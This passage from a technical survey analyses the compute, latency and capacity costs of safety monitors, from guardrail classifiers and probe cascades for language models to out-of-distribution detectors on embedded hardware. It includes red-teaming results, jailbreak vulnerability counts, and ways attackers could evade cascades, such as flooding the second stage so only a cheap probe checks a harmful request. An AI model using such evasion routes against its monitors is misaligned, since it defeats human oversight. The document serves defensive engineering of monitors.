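An average can also hide large differences between kinds of text. In *BabelSafe*, Llama Guard 4 took between 0.16 and 0.28 seconds on ten of the eleven test sets but 0.96 seconds on the eleventh, which raised the average by about a third.

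*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites an experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues in which unrestricted reasoning raised a monitor's latency by 170.7%. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 34.9%. The experiment used eight A100 processors and vLLM.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard without a latency figure, but warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the models can be slow. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Both the effort setting and the policy affect the number of tokens, so an operator would need to time the model with those it plans to use.

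### Why a short test says little about long conversations

People often time a monitor by sending it one short text at a time, for example 512 tokens at batch size one. The illustrative classifier would take about 16 milliseconds to read that text and about 2.9 seconds to read a 50,000-token conversation. The conversation is about 100 times as long but takes almost 180 times as long to read because of attention.

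Caching would avoid this if the classifier had followed the conversation from the beginning, but the cache would take up memory between messages. A monitor with a short input limit would have to split the conversation into pieces and check each one separately, and it could miss harm that depends on text in two pieces.

Safety test sets rarely reveal these problems because their texts are short. Answers in SentGuard's latency test average 160 tokens, and the interactions Guan and colleagues used average fewer than 500. The monitor's own instructions also count towards the input. *Protect* attributes much of the timing variation between the models it tested to their prompt templates, which turn the same user message into inputs of different lengths.

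Testing at batch size one also gives a poor idea of how much a faster processor would help. *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (2025), a blog post with timings of a small monitor, found that an A100 was hardly faster than the cheaper A10G for single requests. According to the post, this is because one request doesn't use the A100's extra computing power. The A100's advantage should be larger with many requests in each batch.

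A single-request test also leaves out queueing. At 16 milliseconds per check, the illustrative classifier could handle about 60 short texts per second, one at a time. At 48 per second, an operator would expect a load of 80% and, by the single-server formula, a mean response time of about 80 milliseconds. But if the real texts were 1,500-token exchanges, each check would take 48 milliseconds and the classifier could handle only about 21 per second, so the queue would keep growing at 48 requests per second.

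## Cascades: when cost depends on the traffic

A cascade can reduce the illustrative classifier's overhead from 11.4% to about 0.6%. An activation probe checks every exchange, and the 8-billion-parameter classifier processes only the few that score above the probe's threshold. If more exchanges cross that threshold, the overhead rises even though the software hasn't changed.

### The expected cost

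Let C₁ be the overhead of the first stage, which checks everything, and C₂ the overhead that the second stage would have if it also checked everything. Then

expected overhead = C₁ + e × r × C₂

The escalation rate e is the fraction of exchanges that the first stage passes on. The factor r is the average length of an escalated exchange divided by the average length of all exchanges. In the illustrative deployment, C₁ is 0.0009% for an all-layer probe and C₂ is 11.4%. If the probe escalates 5% of exchanges and those exchanges are of average length (r = 1), the overhead is 0.0009% + 0.05 × 1 × 11.4%, or about 0.6%.

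Escalated exchanges are probably longer than average, because a long answer gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each ten-token chunk of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of triggering the probe. An answer of 50 chunks then has a 4.9% chance of being escalated, and an answer of 500 chunks has a 39% chance. If escalated exchanges were three times as long as average, the overhead would be 1.7%.

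The overhead is always at least C₁. If a text classifier a third the size of the second stage replaced the probe, C₁ would be 3.8% and the total about 4.4%. Lowering the escalation rate would then save little, because the first stage would account for most of the overhead.

For exchanges of average length, the second stage accounts for most of the cost once one of its checks costs more than 1/e times as much as a first-stage check, where e is the escalation rate. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example from web security, where a fast classifier screens requests and passes suspicious ones to a slower reviewer. If 5% of requests are escalated, the reviewer costs more in total than the classifier when one review costs more than 20 classifications. The illustrative text classifier needs about 12,000 times as much computation as its probe, so halving the escalation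 rate would almost halve the total overhead.

### How Anthropic's classifiers went from 150 to 3.5

Cunningham and colleagues describe three successors to Anthropic's earlier pair of input and output classifiers. They set the earlier pair's compute at 100 and report the successors' compute relative to that.

The single exchange classifier came to 150. The next system, a two-stage cascade, came to 27.8. Its first stage is a small language model that screens all exchanges and escalates about 10% to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The production system came to 3.5. It replaces the small language model with a linear probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

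The expected-cost formula gives totals about a fifth below the published ones. The new Haiku classifier and more efficient serving software cut the cost of checking all traffic from 150 to 50. The small first-stage model costs about a third as much, or 16.7, and escalating 10% of traffic adds 5, for a total of 21.7 compared with the published 27.8. In the production system, the probe costs almost nothing and escalating 5.5% of traffic costs 2.75, compared with the published total of 3.5.

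Longer escalated exchanges can't explain the whole gap. They would have to be 2.2 times the average length to bring the two-stage total to 27.8, and the small model would then account for 60% of the cost, whereas the paper reports about 77%.

The 77% figure suggests a better explanation, in which the small model accounts for 21.4 of the 27.8 and the larger classifier, which 10% of traffic reaches, accounts for the other 6.4. On that basis, checking all traffic with the larger classifier would use about 64.

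| Component | Estimate from the threefold reduction | Estimate from the 77% share | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier on all traffic | 50 | 64 | |
| Small model on all traffic | 16.7 | 21.4 | |
| Larger classifier on 10% of traffic | 5 | 6.4 | |
| Two-stage cascade | 21.7 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Probe and larger classifier on 5.5% of traffic | 2.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A cost of 64 fits everything except the threefold reduction, because it would give a reduction of only 2.3-fold. This is an inference from rounded numbers. The threefold figure may come from different traffic, or it may leave out work that both classifiers do in the live system. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the difference.

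By these estimates, newer models and software account for the drop from 150 to 64, before any cascade is added. Removing the small language model accounts for 21.4 of the later drop from 27.8 to 3.5, and the lower escalation rate accounts for the other 2.9.

The paper also reports that, in an experiment on a collection of attacks, a cascade of this kind achieved a 100-fold reduction relative to running the Haiku classifier on everything. This implies that only about 1% of the classifier's work remained. At the 5.5% escalation rate in production, the reduction would be about 18-fold.

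### One system, three percentages

Anthropic has published three figures for the production system's cost, each with a different baseline.

| Published figure | Baseline | Host model behind the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times cheaper | Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.5% | Earlier pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| About 1% | The host's own compute | Claude Opus 4.0 |

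The first two figures compare monitors with each other. The "over 40 times" comes from dividing 150 by 3.5, which gives about 43. Only the last figure measures overhead on the host.

The three figures are roughly consistent. If the earlier classifiers had the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic reported for its first generation, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8%, close to the 1% in Anthropic's announcement. The comparison is approximate because the 23.7% came from an earlier version with a different host.

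The percentage would be higher on a smaller host. The production test used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that model needed a third as much computation as Opus 4.0, the same monitor would add about 3% overhead.

### What the cheaper systems detect

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack all four systems. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer qualified as detailed if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

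| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, the attackers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. If it had the earlier pair's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The results are good evidence that the large saving did not make the system much easier to attack, but weaker evidence that the system became harder to attack.

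For the last two systems, the researchers also changed the tests by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum reward and giving attackers sample questions. The paid attackers found no *universal jailbreak* (a method that works on all the questions) for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

The production system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about 32% lower than the 0.073% for the version of the earlier classifiers used in the cost comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the production system with the original classifiers, which had a rate of 0.38%. The two-stage cascade refused slightly less than the production system.

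A cascade misses any harmful exchange that the first stage passes as harmless, because the second stage never examines it. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Lowering the first stage's threshold catches more harmful exchanges, but the second stage then runs more often and uses more compute. In the web-security tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, a commercial classifier called Jev escalated at least 97.6% of every type of attack when allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests. With a limit of 0.1%, it escalated between 82% and 97%, depending on the type. Jev's developer does not disclose its training data, which may have included these public attacks.

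### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade on prompts related to cyberattacks. It treats prompts with low probe scores as harmless and those with high scores as harmful, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, sends clear attacks to a second check.

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. With false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks, its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's smaller and faster model. Sending 8% of queries to Flash reduced the error below that of either monitor alone. Sending a random 8% would have reduced it only to about 2.59%, so nearly all the improvement came from choosing which queries to send.

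The paper also reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, combines this figure with the 8%, but the two are hard to reconcile. Deferring 8% of queries should cost about 8% as much as Flash, or roughly 1/12, if those queries are of average length. A cost of 1/50 would mean deferring about 2%.

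The simplest explanation is that these are two points on one curve. The cascade already has a lower error than Flash at 1/50 of the cost, and its error is lowest at 8% deferral. But Kramár and colleagues do not give the deferral rate for the 1/50 point, and they report in their appendix that the point labelled 8% defers only about 3% of queries.

Differences in query length could also explain the gap, since the test data mixed short prompts with the very long ones described earlier. If the deferred queries were a quarter of the average length, deferring 8% of all queries would take only 2% of the compute needed to defer every query.

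The error estimates are also uncertain. Most points on the cost curve have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so the probe, Flash and the cascade could rank differently in another test. Much of this uncertainty comes from training. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, and another 100 could have produced a better or worse winner. They also plotted the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which may make its best point look slightly better than it is.

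The cost estimates exclude *thinking tokens*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Kramár and colleagues, this omission favours the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote many more than the minimum of 128. Flash still gave a better trade-off than Pro at every cost level. An operator's budget should include these tokens, because 500 of them after a 1,000-token prompt increase the reviewer's computation by half and its running time by much more.

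### How traffic changes the escalation rate

For a cascade with one threshold, the escalation rate is

e = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the fraction of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and f the fraction of harmless ones. The table uses the illustrative classifier with d = 95%, f = 5% and exchanges of average length.

| Harmful share of traffic | Escalation rate | Overhead |
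|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.7% |

A test set that is half harmful would therefore overstate the overhead about tenfold for a service where 0.1% of exchanges are harmful. Such sets are common because they provide enough examples of both kinds to measure errors. An operator can correct for this by measuring d and f separately and setting p to the harmful share of the service's own traffic.

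Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) made this adjustment in *StepShield*, a benchmark for monitors of coding agents. Half of their training examples show an agent doing something harmful and unauthorised, but only 8.1% of the test examples do, a rate they consider realistic. With the values of d and f above, the cascade would escalate 50% of the training set and 12.3% of the test set. A public chat service probably has a much lower share of harmful traffic than either set.

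More than a third of the prompts in Google DeepMind's test data are attacks, so the 8% deferral rate doesn't predict the rate for ordinary traffic. That rate could be higher or lower, because a cascade with two thresholds doesn't defer the clearest attacks.

When harmful exchanges are rare, false alarms from the first stage cause most of the overhead. Anthropic's production system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so fewer than one escalation in 100 ended in a refusal. If f doubled from 5% to 10%, the illustrative cascade's overhead would almost double, even with no more attacks.

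The false-alarm rate can rise just because people start using a service differently. Kisielewicz and colleagues took requests that exploit software flaws and replaced the attack with ordinary values. Jev still escalated 37% of these harmless requests. If requests like these grew to 10% of a service's traffic and Jev escalated 5% of the rest, the overall escalation rate would be 8.2%.

Changing the escalation margin can have an even larger effect. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade that escalates inputs whose scores fall within a margin of the decision threshold. On a dataset of toxic text, the threshold was 0.15. A margin of 0.05 escalated inputs scoring from 0.10 to 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 escalated those scoring from 0 to 0.30, which was most of the dataset. Latency rose from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. On the other four datasets, the margin had little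 effect on accuracy.

An operator can set the threshold to keep escalations within a budget, but they may exceed it if the mix of traffic changes. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting the threshold so that escalations stay within the budget with a chosen level of confidence. The method also trains a second probe to predict whether the more expensive model would improve the verdict, since an uncertain case isn't worth escalating if that model will get it wrong too.

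The guarantee held when live data resembled the calibration data. With a strong reviewer, a budget of 30% and an allowed failure rate of 10%, a basic version of the method went over budget in 8.6% of 500 random splits. But the escalation rate varied greatly between kinds of text. The table shows how one policy with an overall budget of 20% behaved on each of the four datasets in the mix.

| Dataset | Escalation rate |
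|---|---|
| Conversations about online harm | 31.8% |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 31.5% |
| Clinical notes | 8.0% |
| Interactions with software tools | 7.5% |

If all the traffic came to resemble the conversations about online harm, the service would exceed its budget by 59%.

Escalating a fixed number of cases from every batch also caps the number of reviews, but the system has to wait for a full batch before choosing, and it uses the whole quota even when a review doesn't help. In one test by Pona and colleagues, the reviewer was less accurate than the probe. With a budget of 80% of inputs, the fixed quota sent the full 80% to the reviewer, while their method sent about 35% and was more accurate.

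With a quota, the second stage also does the same amount of work during an attack as on a quiet day. Attacks often come in bursts. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite earlier research on software vulnerabilities, which found that public disclosure could increase attacks as much as 100,000-fold. An attacker can also overload the second stage with harmless requests that the first stage tends to escalate. Such requests are difficult to block because real customers send unusual ones too.

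### Planning for the worst plausible rate

A cascade's monthly computation depends on its average escalation rate, but it needs enough machines to handle the highest rate. Suppose a service runs enough copies of the illustrative host to answer 100 requests per second. At a 5% escalation rate, the classifier receives five exchanges per second. Each takes 48 milliseconds on the hypothetical accelerator, so a single accelerator is busy 24% of the time.

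At 20%, the same accelerator is busy 96% of the time. The single-server formula puts its mean response time at 1.2 seconds, up from 63 milliseconds. At 30%, exchanges arrive faster than the classifier can check them. A five-minute burst at that rate would leave about 2,750 exchanges in the queue, and the last would wait more than two minutes. After the burst, the classifier would need almost three minutes to clear the queue.

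To avoid this, an operator can estimate the number of second-stage accelerators from peak conditions:

accelerators = peak requests per second × highest plausible escalation rate × seconds per check / target load

The best starting point for estimating the escalation rate is minute-by-minute data from past logs, because a monthly average hides short bursts. The operator can also measure the rate separately for each product, language and type of user, then calculate the overall rate for an unfavourable mix of traffic. Before changing a threshold or updating the host, the operator can use a shadow deployment to see how much the rate will rise. Random audits also need capacity. Auditing 5% of the exchanges that the probe did not flag, as in OpenAI's internal monitoring, would raise a 5% escalation rate to almost 10%.

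The time per check should be based on escalated exchanges and include any reasoning the reviewer writes. Suppose the service peaks at 150 requests per second and the highest plausible escalation rate is 15%. Escalated exchanges are twice the average length, so each check takes about 96 milliseconds. With a target load of 75%, the formula gives 2.9, so the operator needs three accelerators.

| | Average conditions | Peak conditions |
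|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 100 | 150 |
| Escalation rate | 5% | 15% |
| Time per check | 48 ms | 96 ms |
| Accelerators' worth of work | 0.24 | 2.16 |
| Accelerators needed at 75% load | 1 | 3 |

Three accelerators can do 12.5 times the average amount of work, so they would be idle most of the time. At 150 requests per second, the host's arithmetic alone would occupy at least 63 accelerators of the same speed. The second stage could therefore add up to 5% to the hardware, compared with 0.6% to the average computation. An operator can use some of the idle capacity for work that can wait, such as reviewing old conversations.

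If escalated exchanges are of average length and the classifier checks each one once, the overhead cannot exceed C₁ + C₂, or 11.4% in the illustrative deployment. For Anthropic's production system, dividing 1% by the 5.5% escalation rate gives a limit of about 18% on Opus 4.0 traffic. An operator who can afford enough hardware to cover the limit doesn't need to predict the highest escalation rate, although longer exchanges could still push the overhead above the limit.

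Operators with less capacity need to decide in advance what happens when the second stage is full. Holding answers until a check is available preserves the protection but makes users wait. Relying on the probe alone keeps the service fast, but someone could flood the second stage so that only the probe checks their harmful request. Raising the escalation threshold creates a similar weakness. One compromise is to check the highest-scoring exchanges first and hold only those answers, while limiting how many escalations each account can cause per minute.

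## Monitors for perception and embedded systems

If a monitor slows a language-model service, the operator can add accelerators or let requests queue. A car, robot or medical device has a fixed processor, and its camera delivers the next image whether or not the processor has finished the last one. The host, the monitor and any emergency response must together finish within the available time, even when each runs at its slowest.

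### Worst-case execution time and the frame budget

A program's *worst-case execution time* is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and all states the hardware can be in. If the parts run one after another, the system meets every deadline when

host's worst case + monitor's worst case + fallback's worst case ≤ deadline

The *fallback* is whatever the system does after an alarm, such as starting to brake. At 30 frames a second, the deadline is 33.3 milliseconds. The invented budget below compares two monitors for a car's camera. Monitor A takes 0.1 milliseconds for each object the host detects. There are usually about 10 objects, but sometimes 80. Monitor B processes the whole image once.

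| | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Host model, including image preparation | 15 ms | 22 ms |
| Monitor A | 1 ms | 8 ms |
| Monitor B | 3 ms | 4 ms |
| Fallback | Rarely runs | 5 ms |
| Total with monitor A | 16 ms | 35 ms |
| Total with monitor B | 18 ms | 31 ms |

A monitor with an average overhead of 7% can miss its deadline in crowded scenes if its running time grows with the number of objects, while another with an average overhead of 20% always meets its deadline. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes versions of two common detectors that compute a score for every detected object. Limiting the number of objects scored would bound the running time but leave some objects unchecked.

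Even a p99 latency requirement is too weak here, because 1% of frames at this rate is 18 a minute. But the worst case is hard to establish, since the slowest run in a test gives only a lower bound. Engineers can calculate an upper bound from the program and a model of the processor. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) reports that these bounds are more pessimistic for graphics processors (GPUs), because much of how they execute work is hidden. Its analysis lowered the bounds by up to 32.8% compared with earlier methods. *DARIS* (2025) presents a GPU scheduler for neural networks that instead tries to minimise the fraction of missed deadlines. That suits tasks that can tolerate an occasional miss, but emergency braking may not be one of them.

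Other programs on the same processor can also cause missed deadlines. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) timed neural networks for fusion control, including one that had to produce an output 1,000 times a second. When four other programs competed for its processor core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving it real-time priority, which lets a program interrupt ordinary ones, fixed this. A monitor could delay the program it monitors in the same way if the operating system gave both equal priority.

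Competition for memory can be less predictable. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) ran a network on the main processor of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded use. In one of five runs under memory pressure, the network settled at a steady, slower speed. An average over the five runs would not represent the speed of either the slow run or the normal ones.

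Accuracy tests don't reveal timing problems. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared two ways of running the same image classifier ten times a second on a related Jetson computer. Both would have passed accuracy tests, but the experiment found a timing failure.

A system can also keep up with its camera and still react late. The fruit-detection system in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) handles 30 frames a second by working on several at once, but each frame takes 122 to 158 milliseconds to pass through the whole pipeline. A car at 100 km/h would cover 4.4 metres in 158 milliseconds. Each stage of such a pipeline needs to finish within the frame interval, and the total delay needs its own limit.

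### What each kind of detector adds

The 2N rule for language models doesn't work for most image models, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in the image. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25.6 million parameters and needs about 8.2 billion FLOP per image, roughly 160 times what 2N would give. Its last hidden layer produces d = 2,048 features. The table shows estimates of what several out-of-distribution detectors would add to ResNet-50, assuming 1,000 output classes and 32-bit numbers.

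| Detector | Added computation | Added memory |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the final output | Under 0.001% | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.2% | 25 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, 2,048 stored images | 0.1% | 17 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, 1.28 million stored images | 64% | 10.5 GB |
| ODIN | 200% to 300% | Activations from every layer |
| Ensemble of five models | 400% | 410 MB |
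| Dropout repeated 30 times | 2,900% | Almost none |
| Separate autoencoder | Depends on its size | Its own weights and activations |

An output score can be as simple as the host's highest class probability. Distance-based detectors reuse the host's hidden features, as activation probes do, and measure how far a new image lies from the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for the fact that some features vary more than others and that many vary together:

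distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the image's feature vector, μ the average feature vector for a class and C the covariance matrix. The inverse matrix has d² entries, or 4.2 million, and multiplying by it takes 2d² FLOP. Doing this multiplication separately for all 1,000 classes would take about as much computation as running the host. The estimate in the table assumes the detector finds the nearest class average by ordinary distance, then multiplies by the inverse matrix once.

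Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, use a smaller matrix, with d × k numbers instead of d². Their method finds the k directions in which the training data's features vary most, then measures how much of a new feature vector those directions don't capture. With k = 100, the matrix for ResNet-50 would take 0.8 MB instead of 17 MB.

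A nearest-neighbour detector stores feature vectors from training images and compares each new image's features with them. Its memory use and computation grow in proportion to the number of vectors stored. *OODD* (2025) limits this number to 2,048, which makes the comparison equivalent to one extra linear layer.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) measured how such detectors affect running time. A nearest-neighbour detector took 26% longer than an output score on a model that needed 0.89 milliseconds per image, and 4% longer on one that needed 35.84 milliseconds. The percentage fell only because the second model was so much slower. The extra time rose from about 0.2 to 1.4 milliseconds, and this absolute time has to fit in the frame budget.

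*ODIN* changes the image slightly in the direction that makes the host more confident, which tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Finding that direction takes a backward pass through the network, and scoring the altered image takes a second forward pass. If the backward pass calculates only how the output depends on the image, it takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so the total overhead is about 200%. Also calculating gradients for the weights, as in training, raises the overhead to about 300%. The host also has to keep its activations until the backward pass uses them. Inference software for embedded processors often supports only forward passes, so ODIN may not run without changes.

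*Ensembles* compare the answers of several separately trained networks. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network several times, randomly switching off some of its activations on each pass, and compares the results. In both cases, disagreement suggests that the answer is unreliable. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) treats five random passes and five separate models as similar in running time, but the random passes need only one stored network. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), dropout typically needs many samples, so five passes are often too few. Thirty passes of a 10-millisecond host, one after another, would take 300 milliseconds, or nine frames at 30 frames per second. If dropout affects only the last few layers, the system can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last few.

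A *separate autoencoder* compresses the image into a few numbers and, in many designs, reconstructs it from them. Unfamiliar images tend to give unusual numbers or poor reconstructions. Because the autoencoder doesn't use the host's features, its compute, memory and latency depend on its own design and input size.

On the smallest devices, memory can rule out a detector that needs little computation. *TCUQ* (2025) tested monitors on two microcontrollers, one with hundreds of kilobytes of working memory and one with tens. Some of the heavier monitors fitted only on the device with more memory. A covariance matrix for just 128 features takes 66 kilobytes, which could fill the smaller device's working memory.

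### Measurements from 2020 to 2023

*Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) counted operations for several detectors, with the unmonitored classifier set to 1. The Mahalanobis detector came to 4.0, an overhead of 300%, compared with 0.2% in the estimate above. The study used a different design, which reads several hidden layers and includes a gradient step like ODIN's. The gradient step probably accounts for most of the computation, since a forward pass, a training-style backward pass equivalent to two forward passes, and a second forward pass add up to four. The study also measured memory using both a software estimate and the GPU's reported usage, and most of the detectors added a significant amount by both measures.

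The study's own detector adds one output class for unfamiliar images and has almost no overhead. Its average AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.991 for Mahalanobis and 0.917 for ODIN. But many of its best scores were on image collections used in its training as examples of unfamiliar images. On a collection not used in training, the version for the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 scored 0.716, while Mahalanobis scored 0.982. The low overhead is less of an advantage if the detector has to be trained on examples of the unfamiliar images it will encounter in use.

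More computation didn't reliably improve results in the tests by Sjögren and Trygg. Their distance method and dropout with 30 passes performed almost equally well on average, and the distance method did not do significantly better than the host's own confidence score. A Mahalanobis detector with a gradient step did worst, although it did much better in other studies. The difference may be because Sjögren and Trygg restricted it to one layer and gave it no unfamiliar examples for calibration.

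*Hardware-fault monitors* detect faults such as a memory error that flips one bit of a weight and silently changes the host's answer. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes one that also detects corrupted images. The monitor sums the activations in each of a layer's feature maps (the grids of values that its filters produce) and takes a few points from the distribution of those sums, such as the maximum. A small decision tree then compares these points with the ranges seen in normal operation. A bit flip tends to produce a few extreme values, while image noise tends to shift many values slightly.

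For most of the networks, monitoring two or three layers was enough to keep at least 95% of the full version's precision and recall. The effect on running time depended heavily on the host.

| Host | Added inference time |
|---|---|
| Three object detectors | 0.3% to 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.7% |
| AlexNet, a small early image classifier | 53.8% |

The often-quoted 0.3% is therefore the best case. These are also average times in batches of ten on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090, so they are a poor guide to the worst-case time in a car.

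False alarms matter more when a monitor checks every frame. The full version correctly passed 99.6% to 99.8% of negative cases, averaged over fault types. If 0.2% of ordinary frames set off an alarm, a monitor checking 30 frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 17 seconds. Requiring several suspicious frames before reacting would remove many of these alarms but also delay the response to real faults.

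Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested detectors on two small robot cars, one with a Jetson Nano and the other with a Raspberry Pi 4 and Google's Coral accelerator. Their design method searches for smaller images and simpler preparation steps that preserve detection, then tries lower-precision numbers and different ways of scheduling the work. It reduced response time by 37.5% for an autoencoder-based detector, with a 3.5% loss of AUROC, and by 51.2% for one that detects unusual motion, with a 0.7% loss.

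Shrinking the input saved less time than the reduction in size would suggest. The reported AUROC loss for the first detector matches a version that used grayscale images 29 pixels wide instead of colour images 224 pixels wide. That version has about 180 times fewer input values, but most of the response time remained. Half precision usually made the detectors slower on the Jetson's GPU, probably because of the time spent converting numbers, and splitting a detector into separate processes also slowed it down.

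The unoptimised motion detector took an average of 121 milliseconds per frame on the Raspberry Pi's main processor, or about 8 frames a second. The Jetson could run the detector at 20 frames a second, but only if it ran nothing else, and a real car would also have to run the host.

Calculation time is only part of the reaction time, because both detectors use several frames. The autoencoder-based detector accumulates evidence over 20 frames, which take one second at the intended rate. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, though the detector may raise an alarm sooner. The motion detector compares successive images and needs seven of them, spanning 0.3 seconds, before calculating its first score.

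### Measurements on current embedded hardware

Most of a frame's processing time can be spent outside the neural network. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) timed a detector on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful embedded computer. The detector took 2.06 milliseconds, but the whole frame took nearly five times as long. Resizing the image took 2.9 milliseconds, and turning the network's output into a final list of boxes took 1.6.

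A 0.2-millisecond monitor would add about 10% to the detector's running time and 2% to the time for the whole frame. A monitor that needed the image at another size might have to repeat the resizing, which here takes longer than running the detector. Operation counts were a poor guide to speed. One network needed fewer operations than YOLOv5n, a small standard object detector, but was only 7% faster in 16-bit arithmetic and no faster in one 8-bit configuration.

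The Orin also has a neural network accelerator separate from its GPU. Running a monitor there could reduce competition with the host, although the two would still share memory. Such accelerators support a limited set of operations. For example, Yuhas and colleagues had to redesign part of their autoencoder because it used an operation that the Coral accelerator didn't support.

The host's speed can change while the system runs. *RAMS* (2026) switches between object detectors of different sizes on a Jetson Orin. Under light load, it used a detector that took about 10.4 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it switched to a smaller one that averaged 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds, depending on the switching rule, with a p99 of up to 6.1 milliseconds. A monitor that takes a fixed 0.4 milliseconds would add about 4% to the larger detector's latency and about 10% to 12% to the smaller one's. The frame budget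 would still be easier to meet after the switch, which frees at least 6 milliseconds on average.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) reports that a complete monitoring layer on an embedded device raised the median inference time from 12.8 to 13.2 milliseconds, or 3.1%. This increase covers only normal operation. Deciding how to recover from a fault takes 10.8 milliseconds, and another component of the layer takes 41.5. If the two run in sequence, more than 52 milliseconds pass before recovery begins. The 3.1% also excludes the time to reset the system or switch models, which a frame budget has to include if the car depends on those steps.

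### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A monitor that always meets its deadline may still do little for safety. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect the host's wrong predictions. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for this, since the host can fail on familiar images and succeed on unfamiliar ones.

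The paper tested this with an imaginary perfect detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. Across two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, the detector missed more than 7% of the host's errors in most cases. It did best on objects outside the host's categories, where the host can't be right, so every alarm is justified. It did worse on altered images of known objects, such as those that had been blurred or deliberately attacked.

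A detector can miss a much larger proportion of errors when unfamiliar inputs are rare. One of the paper's classifiers is 93.7% accurate on ordinary images and 80.4% accurate on images brightened by a certain amount. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are brightened and the detector flags exactly those. It catches about 20 errors, rejects 80 correct answers and misses about 624 errors on ordinary images. It therefore catches about 3% of all errors, even though it would score a perfect 1.0 in a standard test. Its overhead might be tiny, but it would add little safety in these conditions.

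In object detection, a monitor that scores only the objects the host has found can't score a pedestrian the host has missed, however much computation it uses. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that work in this area concentrates on flagging new kinds of object rather than dangerous failures such as missed pedestrians.

Unfamiliar inputs still belong in the tests. Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, recommend testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because it may detect errors better under some threats than others. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 detectors on a network that recognises handwritten digits and found large differences in performance between threats. The table shows the AUROC of three of the detectors.

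| Detector | Images with added noise | Images with inverted colours |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Energy score | 0.65 | 0.21 |

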